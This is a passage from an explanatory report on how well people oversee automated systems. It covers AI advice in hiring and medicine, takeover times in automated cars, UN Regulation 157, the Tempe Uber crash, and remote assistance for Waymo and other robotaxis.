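About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told both AI groups which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both AIs equally often. Those who decided alone favoured women, but those with the generic AI favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. A warning and the power to override did not prevent discrimination. The payments may have contributed, because they rewarded choosing productive or reliable applicants but not fairness, and the generic AI predicted more accurately (about 91%, against 85% for the fair AI).

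Yet the professionals often went against the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by following every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Encouraging the professionals to override the AI more often might not have helped, because some of their overrides reflected their own prejudices. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing overrides for bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

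### People and AI against the better of the two

The break-even condition suggests that a human check will often lower accuracy when the AI is the better judge. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found this pattern across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, and 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was better.

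Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments with the same design in which people and an AI working together were less accurate than the AI alone on one task, but more accurate than either alone on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

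In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives a hypothetical example in which a diagnostic tool is right 90% of the time and the doctors who check it are right 80% of the time. If a doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's and the doctor overrules the tool whenever they disagree, then for every 100 patients the doctor fixes 8 of the tool's 10 errors but spoils 18 of its 90 correct diagnoses, so errors double from 10 to 20. To improve on the tool, the doctor has to recognise when to defer to it despite disagreeing.

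The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. Its experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, but later evidence suggests that the problem has not gone away. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse studies of people working with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone.

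Combinations of a person and an AI did better when the two handled different parts of the task. But the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too, so dividing it may not have caused the improvement.

### Explanations

Explanations of an AI's advice have helped people catch errors in some experiments, but in others they have only raised confidence or agreement. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports an earlier finding that explanations reduce blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. This may explain much of the difference between the experiments.

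In one study from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles, first alone, then after seeing an AI's answer and finally after seeing an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. After the explanation, accuracy was about the same, at 48.8%, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

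In another study, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers replaced 27.5% of the wrong ones with the correct answer. With explanations from a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, people corrected 47.5%, still less than half. They also accepted more of the right answers, and their overall accuracy was 72.5%, higher than the AI's. Readers can check a written argument against the question, which is probably easier than checking a description of a visual pattern.

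When people can't check the answer, the kind of explanation matters. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed school leavers an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers. The first two columns below are calculated from the paper's results.

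| Shown with the answer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 39% | 53.8% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 45% | 24% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 48% | 35% | 56.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 42% | 25% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53% | 32% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against the answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. That seems too strong, because people who saw the full reasoning made just as many correct judgments. However, those people accepted more answers of both kinds, while the two-sided arguments helped people reject more of the wrong ones. Neither type of explanation would be enough for a system that is rarely wrong. With both, the hit rate was less than twice the false alarm rate, far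 below the ratio of 49 needed when 2% of outputs are wrong.

Explanations also did not improve error detection in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). They raised agreement with correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

Designers shouldn't judge explanations by asking overseers how much they trust the system. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), readers who reported more trust in an AI's reasoning were less likely to have noticed the flaws in it.

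### Showing uncertainty and deciding first

The EDPS recommends that systems give confidence scores to help people judge how reliable the outputs are. The evidence that this helps people notice errors is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found no significant effect from displaying the AI's confidence. One possible reason, which Palod and colleagues cite, is that the scores help people adjust their trust but don't show which of the outputs with the same score are wrong. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." can make people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depends on the phrasing.

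In a separate visual puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, people who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer corrected 37.5% of its errors, compared with 16.2% for people who saw explanations. However, the differences between the groups could have been due to chance. On the logic questions, people who saw probabilities were no more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer.

Showing people the AI's uncertainty may be less useful than using it to decide which cases a person should handle. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the system had used the AI's answer when the AI clearly favoured one option and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when people saw the probabilities and made every decision themselves. This calculation was done afterwards using existing answers, so the approach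 still needs a proper trial.

Another way to reduce anchoring is to have the overseer decide before seeing the AI's decision. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same threshold as people with no AI. But they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got a simple recommendation, and they were not significantly better at telling right from wrong.

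Deciding first can also make people stick to their own mistakes. In the three-stage study by Cohen and colleagues, people who had been more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch when the AI disagreed. Their final answers were right about 49% of the time, although the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports better results when the person and the AI judge independently and a rule combines their answers, so the person doesn't have to decide how much AI advice to take. Deciding first is probably most useful when the overseer is at least as accurate as the system, or when missed errors would do serious harm.

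### Alerts

An alert directs the overseer to outputs that are more likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested alerts in a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI. Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious deliberate errors. One of the two groups also saw information about ChatGPT's general accuracy, plus a traffic-light colour and a score for each recommendation, with the score based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

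This is good evidence that alerts can help, though the trial measured the quality of the doctors' reasoning, not the share of errors they caught. It also tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

The break-even condition shows why alerts could help so much. In the earlier example, the tool gets 20 of 1,000 scans wrong. If an alert flags 18 of the wrong findings and 49 of the right ones, the radiologist checks only those 67, and more than a quarter of them are wrong. With the same 70% hit rate and 5% false alarm rate, the radiologist fixes about 13 errors and creates 2 or 3. Total errors fall from 20 to about 10, instead of rising to 55 as they did without the alert.

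This is optimistic, because findings that wrongly set off the alert will often look suspicious to the radiologist too. But the radiologist's false alarm rate on flagged findings could rise to about 25% before the harm outweighed the good. A bigger risk is that the overseer treats the absence of an alert as proof that an output is right, as may have happened with the cancers the mammography tool left unmarked. The alert also needs to come from something that makes different mistakes from the system it checks, or it will miss the same errors.

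### Work design

An overseer who is bored or unsure what to look for may miss errors however good the display is. The graders in workshops run by Faas and colleagues wanted a clearer role, insight into what the AI could do and how it decided, a chance to contribute something meaningful, and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues combined these needs with research on satisfying work to produce twelve considerations for designing an overseer's screen and tasks. The considerations fit a model in which good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them some control, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands.

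These considerations may well help people notice the AI's errors, but the workshops did not test whether they do. What overseers enjoy can also conflict with catching errors. Some of the graders liked concentrating on answers that were easy and pleasant to grade, which are not necessarily the ones the AI gets wrong.

Feedback is a promising part of work design, because overseers can't learn which errors they miss if nobody tells them. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. In Benk and Miller's experiment, every group became better at telling right answers from wrong ones after a training phase with feedback, although practice alone might explain this. In many jobs, people learn the right answer late or never, so an organisation may have to insert known errors to give its overseers any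 feedback.

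## Taking over from an automated car

The driver of an automated car may have only seconds to notice a problem and act, whereas a radiologist can look at a doubtful scan for another minute. How hard this is for the driver depends largely on whether they have to watch the whole time or only respond when the car signals them to take over.

### Watching and responding

Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026) explains the currently relevant levels. At *level 2*, the car can keep its lane and brake by itself, but the driver must pay constant attention and be able to intervene. At *level 3*, the driver may stop watching the traffic in certain situations, but must be able to take over when the car prompts them with enough warning. At *level 4*, the car needs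 no driver within a defined area, though it may request advice from a person elsewhere (remote assistance).

A level 2 driver is on the loop and has to spot the car's mistakes. At level 3, the car has to detect its own limits, and the driver has to take over quickly. A *hands-free* car may be only level 2, with a driver who still has to watch the road.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), which covers level 2 driving on real roads, points out that many interventions follow no request from the car. In those cases, researchers have no alert from which to time the driver's reaction. Most published takeover times are measured from an alert, so they provide little evidence of whether a level 2 driver would notice a problem unprompted.

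### From the alert to safe driving

Suppose a driver is watching a film when their level 3 car detects roadworks that it can't handle. The takeover then goes roughly as follows, with some overlap between the steps:

1. The car sounds an alert and keeps driving, perhaps more slowly.
2. The driver looks up from the film to the road.
3. They put their hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals.
4. They work out what is happening, such as which lane is closed and whether another car is alongside.
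5. They choose a manoeuvre and begin to brake or steer.
6. They steady the car and drive normally again.

Drivers get their hands and feet into position partly by reflex. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports evidence that the time this takes hardly changes between situations. The review therefore defines takeover time as the time from the request to take over to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%.

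A driver can consciously take over and still not be driving well. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured two stages in 540 takeovers. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and press the button for manual driving, then another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the vehicle. The first stage ranged from 1.95 to 5.55 seconds, and the second from 0.05 to 21.2 seconds. A test that ended when the driver pressed the button would have missed more than half of the average takeover time and most of the variation between takeovers.

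### How long drivers take

A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covered 520 takeover cases from earlier research. Liang and colleagues report that the mean takeover times in those studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. For another set of 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers, they calculate an average of 1.14 seconds. They warn that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

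At 100 km/h a car travels 27.8 metres every second, or about 83 metres in three seconds. The distances for some of the times above are:

| Time | At 100 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds (average in the meta-analysis) | 76 m | 98 m |
| 7.01 seconds (average to regain control in the 540 takeovers) | 195 m | 253 m |
| 19.79 seconds (slowest study mean in the meta-analysis) | 550 m | 715 m |

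A level 3 car should still steer itself for the first part of these distances, but it is also getting closer to whatever it could not handle.

The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning drivers need. Takeover times are usually skewed, with most drivers fairly quick and a few much slower. A small trial, such as the 20-driver controllability test that carmakers use, may include none of the slower drivers.

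Secondary tasks tend to lengthen takeover time, especially if they are mentally demanding. Urgency shortens it. The evidence on age is mixed. One study that Liang and colleagues cite found that older drivers took longer to take over, and another found no significant difference.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a driving simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology. Participants did a memory task as a secondary task while the car drove itself along a two-lane motorway. After 30 to 60 seconds, the car asked them to take over, 7 seconds before it would have crashed. The experiment combined three levels of traffic with three levels of difficulty in the memory task. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), also from Delft, describes nine takeover scenarios, all on straight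 roads to reduce simulator sickness.

Such experiments can separate the effect of a task from the effect of traffic. But the participants know that a request is coming, and they wait at most a minute for it. A driver on a bend who has been watching a film for an hour may well be slower to take over.

Short sessions also provide little evidence about fatigue. Liang and colleagues define fatigue as exhaustion from hard mental work or long, monotonous monitoring, and drowsiness as a strong inclination to sleep. Both can leave a driver with less mental capacity to regain situation awareness, and drowsiness also slows movement. It is hard to estimate how many seconds either adds to takeover time, because the factors that influence it are closely connected and experiments differ in their set-up. The cause of fatigue matters for design because, if monitoring the automation is itself tiring, a level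 2 driver may become less able to intervene the longer the car drives well.

### How much warning to give

Many experiments give distracted drivers a time budget of 7 seconds. Based on the averages from the 540 takeovers, a driver would regain control just as that budget ran out. Liang and colleagues cite one study in which drivers given 7 seconds had low situation awareness, and another suggesting that 7 seconds may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers. Recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds.

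Liang and colleagues propose setting the budget by adding a buffer to the driver's predicted takeover time:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

In the studies compared, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds beyond the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The buffer gives the driver time to finish the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction.

More warning helps only up to a point. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They also use some of the extra time. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites earlier evidence suggesting that takeover time rises by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for each additional second of warning, which leaves about three-quarters of that second as margin.

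Liang and colleagues want cars to adapt the time budget to the driver and the situation. This is promising, but if the car overestimates how quickly a driver can take over, it will give them too little time. A designer could reduce that risk by setting a safe minimum budget that the car can lengthen but never shorten.

Some cars give drivers almost no warning before they need to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a 2025 study, tested two real cars in situations at the limits of their abilities. One car asked the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before it drifted out of its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. No driver could rely on such a late alert, so they would need to be watching already.

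### What UN Regulation 157 requires

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which let a car drive itself within its lane for long periods at up to 130 km/h. Drivers can use them only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. (A separate UN regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, covers level 2 systems.)

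Regulation 157 sets out what must happen when the car reaches its limits:

- **The request.** The car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects an unexpected problem. It must give a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both, and stop any film on its built-in screens.
- **Escalation.** Within 4 seconds the car must make the warning stronger and, if it is still moving, include a physical signal such as vibration.
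- **Waiting.** The car must keep driving during the request. It may slow down, but normally it may not stop.
- **No response.** If the driver has not taken over, the car must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", though no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. A severe failure allows it to begin at once.
- **Stopping.** The car must come to a standstill with its hazard lights on, in the safest place it can reach. If it can't change lanes, it stops in its own lane.

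For an event known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. The regulation normally limits braking for such a stop to 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, a car that kept its speed for the 10 seconds after the request would travel 361 metres, then need at least another 163 to stop, so it would have to make the request more than half a kilometre before the exit.

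If a collision is imminent, the car must brake, up to full force if necessary, or swerve where appropriate, without relying on the driver. The stop at the end is its safe fallback state, although a car standing in a motorway lane is still in danger.

The regulation also tries to stop drivers from taking control before they are ready. During a takeover request, holding the wheel switches the system off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road. But the driver can also override the system by steering firmly enough. The 10-second rule protects a driver who doesn't respond, but it doesn't help one who takes control and then needs several more seconds to drive well. That driver still has the protection of ordinary safety systems such as automatic emergency braking, which the handover must not switch off.

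A later supplement mainly restricted lane changes and clarified some terms, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025).

### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, could drive itself along mapped routes, but its operator had to watch continuously, as a level 2 driver does. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that Uber required her to monitor the road and the system, hold her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and intervene in emergencies. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

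On the night of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 71 km/h.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in its path | Still looking down |
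| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1.0 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car gave no alert when the delay began, and the company relied on the operator to recognise the emergency.

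The time test shows how much depended on the operator watching the road. Police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which means it could have stopped from 71 km/h in about 22 metres. An operator who saw the pedestrian when the radar detected her would have had about 4.5 seconds to understand the danger and start braking hard. One who waited for the alert would have had 0.2 seconds. Investigators found that the operator would have had a clear view of the pedestrian, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

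The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. But the NTSB also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It criticised Uber for cutting the crew from two operators to one and for rarely checking the recordings from the camera that faced her.

The car also lacked a backup, because Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and found that its emergency braking would have avoided a collision in 17. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are optimistic, but they suggest that a standard safety feature could have saved her even if the operator never looked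 up.

### Driver monitoring

Driver monitoring uses signs such as gaze, blinking, head movement and steering to judge whether someone is able to drive. Under United Nations Regulation 157, a level 3 car must detect whether the driver is in the seat, wearing a seat belt and available. The car can treat the driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement. Otherwise it must warn the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must ask the driver to take over.

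Under these limits, if a driver fell asleep just after showing the required signs, the car might not begin to stop for 55 seconds, or about 1.5 kilometres at 100 km/h. It could take 30 seconds to judge the driver unavailable, warn them for 15 and then wait another 10 after asking them to take over. That delay may be acceptable at level 3, where the car is supposed to cope in the meantime, but it would be far too long at level 2.

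The evidence on how well monitoring works is less clear. The regulation requires manufacturers to justify their criteria with documented evidence, but the monitoring rules set no minimum rate for detecting unavailable drivers and no maximum false alarm rate. A buyer therefore can't tell from a system's approval how often it will miss a sleeping driver. Liang and colleagues consider gaze and physical readiness well-tested predictors of takeover time. They regard bodily signals such as heart rate as optional because they are sensitive to noise and circumstances. They recommend combining several kinds of measure to reduce false detections.

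A simple gaze alarm might have helped in the Tempe crash. Seven of the operator's downward glances in the last three minutes lasted at least 3 seconds, so an alarm set at 3 seconds would have gone off repeatedly before the crash. During the final glance, it would have sounded about 3 seconds before impact, which is close to the average takeover time and would have left little time to brake. The earlier alarms would probably have been more useful, if they had led her to put the phone away or Uber to take her off the road. NTSB investigators noted that Uber introduced real-time attention monitoring and brought back the second operator after the crash.

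A gaze alarm can't detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Mercedes-Benz used to offer level 3 driving in the S-Class and EQS, within narrow limits, but has left it out of the revised S-Class. BMW dropped it from the updated 7 Series, probably because too few customers wanted a system that worked only at lower speeds, according to the Pforzheimer-Zeitung. Both companies are promoting hands-free level 2 driving on motorways instead. Mercedes plans to introduce it gradually in Germany and the United States from the end of 2026, at up to 130 km/h in Germany. Drivers can use this system on more roads, but they must keep watching while having less to do.

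China is moving the other way. It granted its first conditional approvals for level 3 cars in December 2025 and is working on a second batch (Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows*, 2026). The government has also published its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 systems (TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*, 2026). Volkswagen is testing level 3 on public roads in Hefei and wants the technology ready by 2027, according to People's Daily's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026), which quotes the head of its Chinese business on the plan. In December 2026, TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported that BYD, a Chinese carmaker, had permission to test at motorway speeds.

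Experience on the road is still limited. The fleet of Arcfox AlphaS cars, one of the first two approved models, had driven just over 150,000 kilometres in total by mid-October 2026, according to People's Daily's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). If a dangerous takeover failure happened once every million kilometres on average, a fleet would have about an 86% chance of driving that far without one.

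## Answering driverless cars' requests for help

A level 4 car has no driver to take over when its software can't interpret something, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, but it can request remote assistance from a person in an operations centre. That person looks when the car sends a request, so the job differs from that of a driver watching the road.

### From question to action

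Much of the public information about remote assistance comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and the other companies' representatives describe roughly this sequence:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation, such as a blocked pick-up area. It may stop or keep driving while it waits for help.
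2. It sends a question, and sometimes a proposed plan. The assistant can see the car's surroundings through its cameras.
3. Software assigns the question to a free assistant. At Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, the assistant must have a certificate for that type of question.
4. The assistant answers, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. The car compares the advice with what its sensors show at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it.
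6. The assistant returns to the pool, and the next question may come from a different car.

Waymo said in its letter to Markey that its cars' questions are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car usually resolves the question itself before anyone replies. The simplest tasks include checking whether a car is clean, and harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. In one example, a Waymo car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

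Some questions call for more judgment. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman lists what the hand gestures of someone directing traffic mean, whose turn it is at a one-lane bridge, and whether an object is really a person.

### How it differs from remote driving and monitoring

A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the car, so a delay in the connection can directly cause a crash. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* explains that a remote supervisor watches the automation and is responsible for noticing when to step in. A remote assistant does neither. Waymo's assistants do not continuously watch any car. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car asks for help.

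An assistant can help only with problems the car recognises. Waymo reported eleven incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Assistants had no reason to look at those cars unless the cars asked for help. A company therefore also needs someone to look for mistakes that the cars don't notice.

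The companies stress that the car always remains in control, but Koopman argues in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* that assistants still perform parts of the driving task, such as deciding whether a light is red or whether a car may pass a stopped school bus. This seems right, because a car that moves off when someone tells it the light is green depends on that answer for its safety, even if no person touches the controls.

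### How many cars per assistant

About 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026)). That is about 43 cars per assistant. Each week, the fleet drove over 4 million miles and provided over 400,000 rides, or on average about 2,400 rides an hour.

Waymo has not published how often a person has to answer or exactly how long each answer takes, so the table below uses assumed values for both to apply the earlier workload formula to an average hour.

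| Questions that a person must answer (assumed) | 30 seconds each | 1 minute each | 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every two rides | 14% of staff time | 28% | 57% |
| One per ride | 28% | 57% | 113% |
| Two per ride | 57% | 113% | 227% |

If each ride led to one question that took 30 seconds to answer, the assistants would be free 72% of the time and could handle more than three times as many questions before falling behind. If each answer took 2 minutes, they could not keep up even in an average hour. They would have less spare time in the evening rush. The 70 assistants also include Waymo's Event Response Team, which deals with collisions and the police, so not all of them are free to answer routine questions.

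The fleet has grown since then. Waymo's two November 2026 recalls each covered 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. If it still had 70 assistants on duty, that would be 64 cars per assistant. In California alone, Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in September (Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), not far below its February total for all cities.

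Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At the February ratio, the larger fleet would need about 470 assistants on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer, because its cars ask for help less often per mile as the software improves.

Waymo also reported that the median one-way signal delay between car and assistant was 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A question and its answer each make the trip once, so an overseas centre adds about 0.2 seconds to an exchange that lasts several seconds. The delay figures don't include the wait for a free assistant, which can be much longer.

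### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares the companies' replies, including their answers to later questions. The main differences are:

| Company | One-way delay | Assistants' driving licences | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | US | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | US | No |
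| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back to it | US, except for a few staff with disabilities | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | US | No |
| Tesla | Not given | US, held for at least 3 years | Yes, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | US or Philippine | No |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | US | No |

Waymo is the only one of these companies with assistants overseas. About half of its assistants are in the Philippines, where they need a local licence and training in US road rules. Markey's office considers this an unprecedented safety risk. A US licence would show that an assistant had passed a test on American rules, but not that they could judge a scene correctly from camera images. A test using recorded scenes would be better evidence of that skill, and Waymo says it already certifies assistants separately for each type of question.

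Markey's office is also concerned about delays, citing research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous. It acknowledges that no research has established how long a delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. Remote assistance can probably tolerate longer delays, because the car keeps avoiding collisions while it waits. But if the scene changes quickly, an old image could still lead the remote assistant to give a wrong answer.

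Delay matters most for Tesla, whose staff can take control of a car moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla did not provide a figure for its delay, but a car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. This makes the car more controllable but adds risks. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* in July 2026 that Tesla had filed a crash report classified as a "remote operator collision".

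Waymo has a more limited tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February, Waymo had used it only in training.

All seven companies refused to say how often their cars need help. In their letters, they make several arguments for treating remote assistance as a supporting service:

- **The car can manage without an answer.** Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway.
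- **The car can reject bad advice.** Zoox says that its cars would not act on outdated guidance that conflicts with reality or creates a safety risk.
- **Raw counts would mislead.** Waymo's cars sometimes ask even when they can confidently proceed, and May Mobility notes that companies have no standard way of counting.
- **The figures are trade secrets.** Waymo argues that they would reveal its engineering progress and plans for growth to competitors.

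The objection to raw counts is reasonable, but Markey had also asked how often a person's input changed the car's driving plan. That figure would be more useful, especially if the companies agreed on a definition and reported it per mile. Motional did disclose that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. This suggests that its software has learned to handle them, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions has fallen.

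Working conditions differ too. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under 8 hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo had the German testing company TÜV SÜD audit its programme in 2025, and the auditors confirmed that it followed an industry code of practice. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but two serious failures followed within weeks of each other.

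### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers in both directions had to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no collision. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people.

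The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The assistant was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake. Delay probably doesn't explain it either, because the stop arms were still out when the car moved off, and an image a second or two old should also have shown them out.

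The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. "No" could mean that the vehicle was something else, that the signals were off or that the assistant couldn't see them. A "no" for any of these reasons would let the car proceed. A safer version would ask, "Are red lights flashing or is a stop arm out?" and offer "yes", "no" and "can't tell". The car would move only after a clear "no". The question should make unnecessary waiting the easier mistake to make, because it does little harm, while wrongly passing a school bus could kill a child.

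The case also shows a limit to the assurance that a car will reject unsafe advice. A car can check a suggested path against a cyclist it has detected, but in Austin it had asked about something it was uncertain of, so it may have had no independent basis for rejecting the answer. The car had been right to stop, and the human's answer led it to make the wrong decision.

One remedy would be to have a second assistant judge independently, at least before a car passes a possible school bus. If each assistant were wrong once in 100 cases and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong only once in 10,000. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the same poor view could mislead them both. A software rule could add a different kind of check by keeping the car still while it detects anything resembling a stop arm.

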